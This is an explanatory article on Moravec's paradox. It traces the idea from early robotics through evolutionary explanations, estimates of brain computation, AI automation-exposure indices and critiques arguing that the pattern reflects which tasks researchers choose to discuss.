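# Moravec's paradox and the comparison of AI progress with evolution

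## What Moravec's paradox says and where it came from

In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) wrote that programmers found it comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Moravec's paradox is the more general claim that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

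Moravec's paradox contradicted what researchers had expected, but it isn't a logical contradiction. Moravec himself added that the split between reasoning and sensorimotor skills was unsurprising in hindsight, since people inherit their eyes and limbs from a billion years of animals whose survival depended on them, while abstract thought is recent. *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) reprints the passage at length. It begins with his impression that, in the early 1970s, some people who had written successful reasoning programs suspected that robotics was doing badly because it attracted weaker minds. He called this "intellectual snobbery". By 1988, so many robots had struggled in so many laboratories that he could attribute the failures to the difficulty of the problem rather than the ability of the researchers.

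### The robots behind the sentence

Early reasoning programs had a good record, which Marvin Minsky reviewed in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982). In 1956 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic that college students found quite hard. James Slagle's calculus program of 1961 got an A on an exam at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and around 1965 Daniel Bobrow's program was solving high-school algebra problems stated in words. Computers could already do the arithmetic of thousands of clerks, and now they had begun to reason as well. Moravec (2000) recalled in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that many people in the AI laboratories concluded that the right program would let the computers they already had match any human skill.

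Then the laboratories attached cameras and mechanical arms. A computer receives a camera picture as a grid of numbers, each giving the shade of one point, and a good picture needs about a million of them. Nothing in the grid marks where a cup ends and the table begins. The first programs looked only for bright cubes on a dark tabletop. Moravec's *Robots That Rove* (1984) reports that even then they found and grabbed a block only sometimes, with luck, although they ran on more powerful computers than the programs that had solved the calculus problems. The best of them took hours over a few blocks. Moravec's *The Universal Robot*, a paper from the early 1990s in a NASA proceedings, puts the reasoning programs at the level of college freshmen and the failing robots below a six-month-old child.

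Both sides of the contrast appear in Shakey, a mobile robot from about 1970 at the research institute SRI in California. Its planning program could work out that, to reach a block on a platform, the robot should find a wedge, push it against the platform and drive up it. Fourteen years later, Moravec still considered the planner unmatched. But Shakey's vision program worked only among clean walls and a few large smooth blocks, and it needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene.

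Moravec's first-hand experience of failure came from the Stanford Cart, a wheeled platform with a television camera, steered remotely by a large mainframe computer. By 1980, its most ambitious program could guide it through a clutter of arbitrary obstacles to a point some distance away. The Cart moved one metre at a time. After each metre, the computer spent about 15 minutes estimating the obstacles' positions in three dimensions from the camera images and planning the next metre. The program only had to detect that something was in the way, without recognising what it was.

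The Cart took five hours to cross a large room, which was as long as its batteries lasted. Moravec later gave the distance as 30 metres, but in his 1984 account he gave it as about 20. The shorter figure fits the rest of that account better, because the Cart took a quarter of an hour for each step of about a metre, so 20 metres would take five hours and 30 would take seven and a half. Either way, it covered a few metres an hour, a pace he called "sluglike". Neptune, its successor at Carnegie Mellon University, crossed a room in just under an hour.

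The contrast Moravec described in 1988 was real, but the evidence for it came from computers at one level of power. Computing got steadily cheaper after 1960, yet Moravec reckoned that the machines available to robot researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second until around 1990. AI had lost its early funding and was using old equipment, and later savings went into smaller and cheaper computers instead of faster ones. A single image could fill the memory of such a machine, and serious analysis of it took hours. These computers were strong enough for checkers but, if Moravec's estimates of the brain are anywhere near right, far too weak for sight.

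### A scale in three steps

Moravec gave rough numbers for the contrast. He wrote that the average computer of the day was a million times more powerful than a human being at arithmetic. Computers and people were about equal in very narrow areas of rational thought, such as playing chess or proving theorems. The average computer was a million times less capable than a human at perceiving the real world and controlling movement through it, so its relative ability differed by a factor of a trillion between arithmetic and these tasks.

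His example for arithmetic was the calculation of pi. William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits by hand and finished in 1873, but he had made a mistake that left every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989, a new computer calculated more than a billion digits during a trial of a few months.

These three comparisons rest on different kinds of measurement, so they are hard to place on a single scale. Moravec could compare output for arithmetic and results against human opponents for chess, but he had to estimate for perception because nobody had a program with human-level sight to time. He compared the nerve circuits in the retina that detect edges and motion with computer programs that do similar work, and concluded that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match one retina. Scaling that up to the whole brain gave ten trillion. The "million times less capable"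 figure is therefore an estimate of missing hardware, and it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does.

Besides seeing and moving, Moravec also put common-sense knowledge, intuitive problem solving and visual problem solving on the bottom step. His example was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles. The program has no camera or arm, so its failure isn't one of sensorimotor skill, meaning skill at perceiving and moving, such as walking, grasping or recognising objects.

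Later writers have stretched the term in the same way. In April 2024 Gurevich and Blass asked Google's chatbot Gemini how many animals there would be after shutting two of one kind and three of another in a closed space. Gemini answered that there would be five, and still five after a month, without allowing for predators, deaths or births. Gurevich and Blass called this a rediscovery of Moravec's paradox, and noted that Gemini already did better in early May. This may be the same phenomenon, but a machine could acquire a good deal of common sense from text and still be as bad as ever at handling blocks, so anyone testing the paradox has to specify which of these two "easy" skills they mean.

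### Minsky, Brooks and Pinker

Minsky noticed the reversal before Moravec did. In 1982 he described "a somewhat unexpected paradox": expert adult thinking is often simpler than children's ordinary play. Moravec set out the main contrast in 1984.

Minsky gave a different reason, based on the amount and variety of knowledge the programs needed rather than on how long ago a skill evolved. Slagle's calculus program contained about 100 facts, most of them simple. Terry Winograd's program of about 1970, which handled children's building blocks, needed about a thousand fragments of knowledge of many kinds, including shape, colour, space, time, words and syntax. Each kind had to be stored and used in its own way, and the kinds had to interact. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), under the heading *Uncommon Sense*, Minsky made the point in terms of training. A specialist who has mastered one style of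 representing knowledge can easily add to it, while someone learning a few diseases, a few kinds of law case and a few orchestral scores has to start afresh each time.

He also offered an explanation for why people misjudge the difficulty. When he and Seymour Papert developed a block-building robot at MIT in the late 1960s, they had to work out even the rule against taking a block out of a tower to build that same tower, which people follow without noticing. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," Minsky wrote in another part of the book, *Easy Things Are Hard*. This claim about introspection could explain why researchers were surprised, but not why the robots were bad.

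In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, criticised early AI researchers for taking intelligence to be whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess, symbolic integration and theorem proving. Telling a coffee cup from a chair, or walking on two legs, didn't count. Brooks was attacking a definition of intelligence, whereas Moravec compared the difficulty of tasks. Brooks's criticism led him to a programme of work on robots that sense and act without a reasoning layer.

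The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known short version in *The Language Instinct* (1994): "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard." His examples of a four-year-old's abilities are recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. The last involves language, which Moravec's sentence about the one-year-old leaves out. Pinker also predicted from this reversal that the new machines would endanger the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades. This goes further than Moravec's sentence, which described what programmers had found so far, because the prediction holds only if the reversal lasts and employers act on it.

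### Four claims under one name

People who invoke Moravec often have more in mind than the sentence about checkers. At least four claims go about together.

The pattern is that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. The explanation is that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving but very little time to refine abstract thought. The speed comparison is that machines improve millions of times faster than brains evolved. In 2000, Moravec calculated that they improve ten million times faster. The range claim is that a machine that has only just matched the weakest person at some task will soon be better than the best.

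Chess can illustrate the terms needed for the range claim. The human range at chess has someone who learned the rules this morning at the bottom and the world champion at the top. A program is sub-human at chess if it loses to the beginner and superhuman if it beats the champion. The crossing time is the number of years between the first program to match the beginner and the first to beat the champion.

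These words apply only to a stated task, not to a machine as a whole. Around 1990 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the top 100 chess players in the world, but someone had to type in the moves. Moravec remarked that robotics could have offered only a complicated and unreliable machine for picking up the pieces and putting them down.

Any of the four claims can hold while the others fail. Minsky accepted the pattern but explained it by the variety of knowledge that play requires, without appealing to evolution. The evolutionary account of which skills are intrinsically hard could also be correct without the pattern appearing. If old skills are harder to build, but laboratories spend nearly all their money on vision and almost none on algebra, machines might have good vision before they can solve equations.

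How much faster machines improve than evolution did doesn't determine which skills they acquire first. Machines could improve ten million times faster and still learn walking as easily as calculus. The speed comparison also doesn't determine how long machines take to get from beginner to champion level, because that depends on how wide the human range is. Suppose a machine's performance, on some suitable measure, doubles every year. At that same speed relative to evolution, it would cross the human range in a little over three years if the champion is ten times better than the beginner, but would take about twenty years if the champion is a million times better.

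If machines cross the range of human ability quickly, that neither proves nor disproves the pattern, since they might pass people as quickly at folding laundry as they do at checkers. Two early remarks bear directly on the range claim. Minsky held that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation already has most of the mental power of the greatest thinkers, which would make the range narrow. Moravec saw no reason to think that human equivalence was an upper bound, so machines need not stop at the top of the range. Neither man estimated how long machines would take to cross it.

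## The view that long-evolved skills are the hardest to build

Moravec attributed the paradox to how long each kind of skill had been evolving. In the 1988 passage that Gurevich and Blass reprint, he dated the first multicelled animals to about a billion years ago. From then on, animals competed for space, food and mates, and the winner was often the one that could most quickly "produce a correct action from inconclusive perceptions". He estimated that abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so on these figures perception and movement have had about ten thousand times as long to improve.

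### Why reasoning only seems hard

Moravec's account depends on a claim about how people judge difficulty. Multiplying two long numbers seems harder than picking a friend out of a crowd because people feel the effort only when multiplying. Moravec thought this effort showed only how badly equipped people are for multiplication, and that early computers seemed brilliant at arithmetic because people are so bad at it. He estimated that people use tens of billions of neurons in the brain's vision and motor systems to process about one digit a second. If an engineer could rewire the brain into ten billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, he reckoned it would outperform those early computers by a factor of a million.

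On this view, the paradox arises largely because machines are measured against people, who are highly skilled at seeing and moving. Human vision is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, so it is harder for a programmer to match than human skill at checkers, which is a recent improvisation. A program could beat most people at algebra and still be far below the best possible algebraist, while a well-engineered robot could walk worse than a toddler.

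Moravec (1980) was already working towards this argument in his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*. He pointed out that imaging eyes and complex nervous systems arose independently in several lineages that moved about, but are absent from plants and from animals fixed in one place. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, a billion years ago, was a sort of worm with a few neurons. Octopuses nevertheless have good eyes and large brains, while most of their slow-moving shellfish relatives are nearly blind. Four years later Moravec added rough neuron counts. Animals that stay put need about a hundred neurons and slugs a thousand, but imaging vision alone takes a billion. A moving animal keeps meeting new situations and can die of a wrong response, so selection favoured general methods over specialised ones.

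These examples support the claim that a mobile life rewards good perception, but they are harder to reconcile with the claim that reasoning is new. In one, an octopus trying to get a lobster out of a corked fishbowl probed the bowl from several sides, then held it with three or four tentacles and pulled out the cork with another. Moravec also mentions elephants that stuffed mud into the bells around their necks so they could steal bananas at night. If these animals were working out what to do, planning is much older than 100,000 years, and planning was the part of Shakey that worked. Moravec's date is plausible only if "abstract thought" means something narrower, such as reasoning with symbols.

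The billion years is also an overestimate. In 1980 Moravec put the first imaging eyes in the human line at about 450 million years ago. The lower figure barely weakens his argument, since 450 million years is still 4,500 times as long as 100,000 years.

Moravec had no separate measure of how hard reasoning is. He wrote that abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult", but his main evidence was that programs could already do some of it, which was the fact he was trying to explain. In Gurevich and Blass's article, a dialogue with a former student, the student doesn't believe that deliberate thinking is intrinsically easy. Nothing in Moravec's passage settles the disagreement.

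A long evolutionary history also doesn't show that a skill is hard for engineers to build. The AI researcher John McCarthy made a related objection to an earlier paper by Moravec, which argued for neural nets, programs made of many simple connected units, on the grounds that animals have them. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, McCarthy (1976) called this argument fallacious because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution." Neural networks have since become the standard way to build AI systems, which makes his example a poor one, but his logic holds. Hundreds of millions of years of selection on eyes may show how hard it is to get good eyes by modifying earlier animals, but an engineer doesn't have to work that way.

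### Erdil's two conditions

In December 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published Ege Erdil's revised version of the explanation, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Erdil (2024) thought that Moravec had captured something important, but that a skill is hard to match only if it is old and also mattered greatly to survival and reproduction. Age and importance together determine the optimisation pressure on the skill, meaning how strongly, and for how long, natural selection has rewarded better performance.

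Natural selection is slow even when a trait gives a large advantage. Erdil's example is antibiotic resistance, which can take hundreds of generations to predominate in laboratory bacteria even though it is extremely valuable to them. A skill that gives only a slight advantage could therefore evolve for a very long time and still not be very good.

Erdil's counter-example to Moravec is communication. Computers exchange data far faster than people can talk, even though animals have signalled to one another for so long that, on age alone, people should be hard to beat at it. Erdil attributes this to weak selection. An animal benefits from good eyesight whether or not others have it, but it gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly. There was therefore little pressure to improve communication until human culture began to change quickly.

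The point about selection is plausible, but bandwidth is poor evidence for it. A cable carries more information than a voice because of what it is made of. A car is likewise faster than a cheetah, even though the cheetah's ancestors were under intense selection for speed. The cable's speed therefore doesn't show that selection for communication was weak. A fairer test would compare how well a person and a machine make themselves understood.

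Erdil adds that more time for evolution helps only if a better design exists. If natural selection had found the best possible eye within a few million years, the next few hundred million would have added nothing. He takes the poor performance of AI systems on some tasks as evidence, though not decisive evidence, that the extra time did help. This reasoning is circular in the same way as Moravec's, because it uses the machines' failures both as evidence for the theory and as what the theory explains.

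### What fits in the genome

Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain have a billion years of experience encoded in them. The size of the genome limits how much of that experience could be passed down through DNA.

The human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them, called synapses. Each connection in an artificial neural network has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength, and training adjusts these weights. If each synapse is like one weight and takes one byte (eight bits) to store, then all of a brain's weights would take up 100 trillion bytes, or 100 terabytes.

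The genome is about three billion base pairs long. Each base pair has four possible values and so takes two bits to store, for a total of six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Erdil's figure of 400 megabytes is too low unless he is assuming some compression he doesn't mention. The correction doesn't affect his argument, because the synapses would still need about 130,000 times as much space as the genome has, rather than 250,000 times. Even if a synapse needed only one bit, the genome would be too small by a factor of more than 16,000. People also share a good part of their genome with plants, which have no brains.

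So the genome can't list the strengths of a person's synapses. Erdil concludes that it can only specify more general things, such as the brain's layout, how it learns, and some basic instincts. The synapses then get their strengths as the child learns. In AI terms, evolution resembles a search for a good network design and training method, and the training itself happens within one lifetime.

The old part of vision is the system people inherit for learning to see, rather than a billion years of facts about cups and faces. This system learns about such things very well from the experience of one childhood, and engineers find that ability hard to match.

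The argument limits how much detail the genome can specify, but much of an animal's skill could still be inborn. A short instruction can produce a large structure if the structure repeats, as the same small circuit does across the retina. A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, so it can't have learned much of that from practice. The claim that most of the brain's settings come from learning is therefore safer than the claim that evolution supplied no ready-made skills.

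### The computation in a lifetime of learning

If a brain is a network that trains during life, we can ask how much computation the training takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Erdil treats each firing of a synapse as roughly one such operation, a multiplication combined with an addition. A synapse fires between once and 100 times a second on average, so 10^14 synapses perform between 10^14 and 10^16 FLOP a second. He notes this is similar to the raw processing power of an H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

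Thirty years is roughly a billion seconds, or 10^9. Multiplying gives the total for a person up to the age of 30:

10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP.

The factor of 100 between the two ends comes entirely from uncertainty about how often synapses fire. The range leaves out a further uncertainty, which is that one firing might be equivalent to more or less than one operation, since a synapse is not an arithmetic circuit.

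Erdil used this estimate to work out what the brain is good at. At Epoch AI, he and his colleagues attributed differences in performance between AI systems to computation, data and algorithms. By late 2024 the leading AI systems already used more computation than his estimate for a brain, and in his view much more data. He reasoned that they would have been superhuman if their algorithms had been as efficient as the brain's. They weren't superhuman, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. It plainly doesn't for others, since many language models, the systems behind chatbots, could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately, which no person can do. On this account, Moravec's paradox is about which tasks are covered by the brain's best algorithms and the eyes and ears that support them.

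Whether AI systems had more data than the brain depends on how one counts the data. Gurevich and Blass quote a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who put the text used to train a large language model at about 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it. But a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the visual part of the child's brain has received about 10^15 bytes, 50 times as much as the text. LeCun inferred that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world.

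Both men can be right, since a language model has far more language to learn from than any person, and a small child takes in more bytes of visual data than a language model does of text. But what a child sees barely changes from one moment to the next, so the byte count probably exaggerates how much the child can learn from it. Machines may also do well at language and badly at handling objects because they have had more language data to train on. Erdil accepts this as a separate factor. He expects people to automate a task sooner if there has been little evolutionary selection for it, and also if an AI system can train on far more examples of it than a person meets in a lifetime.

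### Variation between people as a measure

Nobody can directly measure how strongly selection acted on chess-like reasoning or on balance. Erdil proposed using how much people differ in an ability as an indirect measure, reasoning that heavy selection leaves a population with similar abilities. Genes don't make one person's metabolism ten times as energy-efficient as another's, but he thinks they could easily make one person ten times as productive as another at mathematical research.

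Erdil used the same idea to explain why the paradox surprises people. They judge how hard a skill is by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Since nearly everyone controls their muscles well and very few people play chess well, chess looks harder than language, and language looks harder than muscle control. He thinks the true order is the reverse.

The resulting rule is that machines should take over a task earlier when the best people are further ahead of the median person with equal training. Training has to be equal because practice also makes people differ. Erdil said the measure doesn't always work well and offered it as one signal among many.

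On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Erdil's essay also appeared, one reader objected that walking and talking seem easy only because adults can't remember learning them. Another answered that the relevant measure is how many people succeed after putting in the effort, and that almost everyone learns to walk. The first reader then pointed to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whose level hardly anyone could reach however much they trained.

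The reply was that walking and running are ancient skills, but gymnastics and basketball are not. The fastest marathon took about two hours, and a random thirty-year-old could perhaps walk the distance in nine, 4.5 times as long. A random person with 4.5 times as much thinking time would still lose to the best chess players. However, time is the result in a marathon, while in chess it is a resource that the player uses to get a result. The size of a gap between people depends on the unit, and running and chess have no common unit.

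Equal training is also almost impossible to arrange. By the age of ten, children have spent thousands of hours walking, and most have spent very few on chess. Heavy selection or this practice could explain why they walk about equally well.

A more basic difficulty is that people can also perform alike because a task is simple. Clerks who copy figures from paper forms into a spreadsheet probably produce much the same result. By this measure, the job would count as hard to automate, yet it is an obvious candidate for a computer. The measure can only work among tasks complicated enough for people to perform differently, and deciding which those are requires some other idea of difficulty.

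### Early and late jobs

Erdil therefore expected machines to do software engineering relatively early, along with the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research. He expected the same of arts that need no special physical skill, such as writing novels, composing music and making digital images, and of a large part of senior management, especially the work that people can do remotely.

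His reasons differ somewhat by job. Software has plenty of training data because its many programmers publish a lot of code. Research has less, and he thought developers would have to generate examples artificially or pay people to produce them. Management is a very new skill that people are bad at, but data is scarce and there are social and legal reasons to keep a human in the job. He therefore expected AI to make managers much more productive rather than replace them.

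Erdil expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate, because it demands dexterity and close perception. He didn't think working in person was enough to protect a job, noting that teachers and pharmacists generally do so without needing complicated physical skills. Pinker's forecast, by contrast, counted receptionists among the safe jobs. Much of a receptionist's work is conversation, and Erdil considers language a recently evolved skill.

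These predictions are about order, not dates. They also allow for exceptions, since Erdil can attribute a skill's late arrival to heavy selection or to a lack of data. A fair test would have to establish how much data each job offers before comparing the predictions with the order in which machines acquired skills.

### An index of American jobs

Jacob Schaal of the London School of Economics turned Erdil's ideas into a score for the whole American labour market in October 2025. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, started from O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes more than 900 occupations as a list of over 19,000 tasks. He had three AI models score each task from 0 to 2 on four factors, where 2 always means easiest to automate:

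- Performance variance is how much trained professionals differ at the task. Drawing blood scores 0 and devising a trading algorithm scores 2.
- Data abundance is how many digital examples of the task exist. Adjusting machinery by feel and sound scores 0 and debugging software scores 2.
- Tacit knowledge is what workers know from experience and find hard to put into words. The scale runs backwards, so inspecting an event venue, which takes a lot of it, scores 0, and copying forms into a spreadsheet scores 2.
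- The algorithmic gap is how far the human brain is ahead. Repairing plumbing scores 0 and writing software documentation scores 2.

The task's score is the plain average of the four. A task with 2 for variance, data and the algorithmic gap and 0 for tacit knowledge would get 1.5. Schaal averaged the scores from the three models and then averaged over the tasks in each occupation, counting the core tasks twice.

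Management, the sciences and the technical occupations grouped as STEM were the most exposed categories, and maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least. Among single occupations, online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers ranked near the top, and riggers, power-line repairers and quarry rock splitters ranked at the bottom. Better-paid occupations tended to score higher. Schaal's results correlated at 0.72 with an index by Eloundou and colleagues of whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, and correlated negatively with three well-known indices that predate language models.

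Schaal calls these results consistent with Moravec's paradox and with the evolutionary explanation, but his instructions to the models made any other result very unlikely. He told them that high variance "suggests the task hasn't been optimized through evolution" and that such a task may be easier to systematise. He also told them to give the lowest score for the algorithmic gap to any task that requires significant physical manipulation. Construction work scored low because the instructions defined it as hard. The index is useful for showing what the theory implies when applied consistently to a large number of jobs, but it is not evidence that the theory is true.

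The agreement between models doesn't change this. Scores from the two better models had a correlation of 0.81, but both models received the same instructions and probably trained on much of the same text. The third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, returned usable scores for only about 60% of tasks and rated almost anyone called a "technician" as highly exposed. Schaal suspected that the word itself raised the ratings, and that this explained why pharmacy technicians were among the five most exposed occupations. He didn't check any of the scores against human ratings, though he recommends doing so.

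The variance factor also differs somewhat from Erdil's measure. Erdil compares the best people with the median person after equal training, whereas Schaal used the models' estimates of how much professionals in the same occupation differ. People who can't do a job well tend to leave it or never get it, so professionals may look similar even when people in general differ a lot. Someone would have to measure actual workers to find out, and then wait to see which tasks machines took over.

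### Skills that nobody can explain

Schaal's tacit-knowledge factor comes from a different explanation of why some skills are hard to automate. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "We can know more than we can tell." People can recognise a face among a million others without being able to say how. In 2014 the economist David Autor called the problem this creates for automation Polanyi's paradox. A programmer has to spell out a procedure for the computer, and for many skills nobody knows the procedure.

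This supplies, without relying on evolution, a step missing from Minsky's remark that people are least aware of what their minds do best. If programmers have to write down the rules, they can't program a skill that people perform without awareness, however simple the rules might turn out to be.

While programmers wrote the rules by hand, the two explanations led to similar conclusions about the one-year-old's skills, because seeing and walking are both ancient and impossible to put fully into words. Even then, the explanations led to different conclusions about some adult skills. Autor thought that computers would take over routine work with clear instructions, such as clerical work. He thought they would struggle with manual work in changing surroundings, as Moravec would expect, and also with the abstract work typical of managers and professionals, which needs intuition, creativity or persuasion.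 Erdil expects parts of that abstract work to be automated early, because it is evolutionarily new and people vary greatly in how well they do it.

Schaal's index reflects this disagreement but doesn't resolve it. Tasks that score as easy on the other factors tend to score as hard on tacit knowledge, and better-paid jobs need more tacit knowledge. Management ranks as highly exposed because the average gives tacit knowledge only a quarter of the weight. Someone who agrees with Autor could give it more weight and would get a different ranking.

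Machine learning separates the two explanations further. A programmer no longer has to specify what makes a face recognisable, because a network can learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs. Polanyi's obstacle should therefore disappear wherever there are enough examples, however old the skill is. If the evolutionary explanation is right, an old and heavily selected skill should remain harder even with plenty of examples, because the machine is still being compared with a much better learner.

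The board game Go is a useful case because it is new in evolutionary terms but depends on judgements that experts can't fully explain. The evolutionary account implies that Go should never have been especially hard, whereas Polanyi's implies that it should have been hard for hand-written programs and become easier once programs could learn. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the Google subsidiary DeepMind that had learned from large numbers of earlier games, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. This fits Polanyi's account fairly well, although Go also has far more possible moves than chess, which would have held back the older programs even if experts could fully explain their judgements.

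Vision is the opposite case, an ancient skill that programs can learn from huge numbers of photographs. Erdil writes that in the 2010s programs matched people at outlining objects in pictures. Fluent chatbots came later, although language evolved much more recently than vision. This order is hard to explain by a skill's age alone, and easier to explain if the number of examples matters more. But the two tasks aren't equally demanding, because outlining objects is a small part of vision, while conversation is a large part of language.

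A better test would be a long-evolved skill whose rules people can state. Walking comes close. Engineers can write down the mechanics of a leg, so they have less reason to expect trouble under Polanyi's paradox than under the evolutionary explanation. It would favour Moravec and Erdil if walking robots stay clumsy despite good equations and a lot of training, and Polanyi if they improve about as fast as programs for newer skills with similar amounts of training.

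In practice, machines rarely get similar amounts of training on old and recent skills. People do much of their recent, abstract work in writing, which leaves text that machines can learn from. A plumber tightening a joint leaves no record of how it felt. Both explanations therefore predict that machines will be slow to learn plumbing, so slow progress would give little support to either. Both also depend on there being a real pattern to explain, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would have to record touch and movement on roughly the scale of text, then see whether the old skills were still harder to learn.

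## The view that the paradox reflects which tasks researchers discuss

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University thinks the paradox mainly reflects which problems AI researchers consider worth working on, and that it can't predict what will be easy or hard for machines. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), an essay in his newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, he objected that nobody has ever tested whether the pattern is real, although AI researchers he respects repeat the paradox as a fact.

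One could test the paradox by taking a sample of tasks, measuring how hard each is for people and for machines, and plotting the two difficulties against each other. But deciding which tasks belong in the sample is difficult.

### How leaving out tasks creates a reversal

Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing tic-tac-toe. Programmers solve thousands of these without anybody remarking on it. Others are hard for both, such as picking hit songs, predicting share prices or reading undeciphered ancient scripts. Researchers make almost no progress on these, so they don't talk about them much either.

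The remaining tasks are either easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. Narayanan puts soccer in the first group, and thinks such tasks attract researchers because people have shown that they are possible. He puts web search in the second group. Companies invest heavily in it because it makes people much more productive. Anyone who considers only these two groups will find that what is easy for people is hard for machines and vice versa, whether or not that is true of tasks in general.

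Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each of the four groups. Whether a task is easy for people then gives no clue to whether it is easy for machines, and the correlation is zero. Now suppose that researchers discuss all 200 tasks on which people and machines differ, but only 10 from each of the other two groups:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 10 | 100 |
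| Hard for people | 100 | 10 |

To get the correlation for a table like this, multiply the two cells where people and machines agree, subtract the product of the two where they differ, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Each total is 110, so the square root is 110 × 110:

(10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110) = −9,900 / 12,100 ≈ −0.82

The tasks are the same as before, but selecting which ones to discuss has turned a correlation of zero into a strong negative one. Selection can even make a positive correlation negative. Suppose 150 tasks were easy for both people and machines, 150 were hard for both, and 50 were in each of the two groups that were easy for one and hard for the other. The correlation would be +0.5. If researchers discussed only a tenth of the tasks in each of the first two groups but all of the rest, the correlation among the discussed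 tasks would be −0.54.

This arithmetic shows only that selection could produce the paradox. Narayanan doesn't count the tasks in each group, and it's hard to see how anyone could. Judging brightness might be one task or a thousand, depending on how finely someone divides it, so the correlation over "all tasks" has no definite value until someone chooses a list.

### What existing lists of tasks show

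*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) shows how much the list of tasks matters, although the study had a different aim. The researchers gave 100 puzzles of five types to people recruited online, and gave each puzzle 100 times to three AI models. Both people and models could solve the puzzles reliably, so the researchers compared effort. They used the median time people took to answer and the median length of the reasoning the models generated before answering.

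Within each puzzle type, the puzzles that took people more effort also tended to take the models more effort, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. When the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations became negative, between −0.51 and −0.32, mainly because of two types. Arithmetic puzzles, which involve making 24 from four whole numbers, took people the most effort and the models the least. Finding the shortest path through a maze took the models the most effort and people less than average. This looks much like Moravec's paradox, but the result depends on which five puzzle types the researchers chose, and a different five could have given a positive correlation.

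On other lists, tasks that are harder for people also tend to be harder for machines. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents, which are models that can carry out a series of actions by themselves, on long computer tasks. Of the tasks that people expected to be hard, 76.3% were also hard for the agents, compared with 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. The researchers attribute the still high figure for easy tasks to the demands these tasks make on perception and interaction.

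*CogToM* (2026) tests whether language models can work out what other people think and feel. Models generally did better on tasks where human experts agreed more often about the answer. But on a group of perception tasks where the experts always agreed, the models' average accuracy was below 30%.

These results are evidence against a general rule that tasks get easier for machines as they get harder for people, but they are compatible with a narrower claim about perception. However, none of the lists is a neutral sample. People who design tests for AI have little reason to include tasks that every model already does perfectly, so the lists leave out many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, as Narayanan describes.

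### Hard for whom, and in what sense

Some readers of AI as Normal Technology replied in the comments that the paradox was never supposed to cover every task. One described it as just the irony that chess and calculation are trivial for a simple computer while filling a dishwasher is hard. Moravec's own sentence does cover only a few skills. If the paradox is this narrow, it doesn't matter that nobody mentions tic-tac-toe. But then forecasters can't use it to predict whether machines will master law before plumbing, which is the kind of question they use it for.

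Another reader explained the contrast by the amount of information involved. Each of the 64 squares on a chessboard is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, which four bits can record, so the whole board fits into 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Exabytes (billions of billions of bytes) wouldn't be enough to describe the full physical state of a flower. But the comparison is uneven, because picking a flower doesn't require knowing its full physical state. A small description also doesn't make a problem easy. A Go position fits into about 72 bytes, yet programs took much longer to master Go than chess.

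A third suggestion was that formal reasoning suits computers because people designed both. They invented formal systems by leaving out the noise of the real world, then built computers on the same principles. This would explain Moravec's contrast without appealing to evolution, and it applies best to the programs of his day, which followed explicit rules.

One critic objected that Narayanan uses "hard" to mean at least three things: requiring a lot of experience to do well, taking a long time, and being unpleasant. Soccer is hard for most people in the first sense. Web search is easy for anyone who can read, and doing the same job by hand is only slow and boring. This objection is right, and it applies to Narayanan's own chart, where both of his main examples could change places depending on which meaning is used. It applies equally to everyone who cites the paradox without defining "hard".

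In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute listed "Easy things are easy and hard things are hard" as one of four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. Researchers at DeepMind had described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", and she asked, "Challenging for whom?" She gave the counterexample of charades, borrowed from the psychologist Gary Marcus. The game is easy for people, but it requires acting, language and an understanding of other minds, which put it far beyond any AI system of the time.

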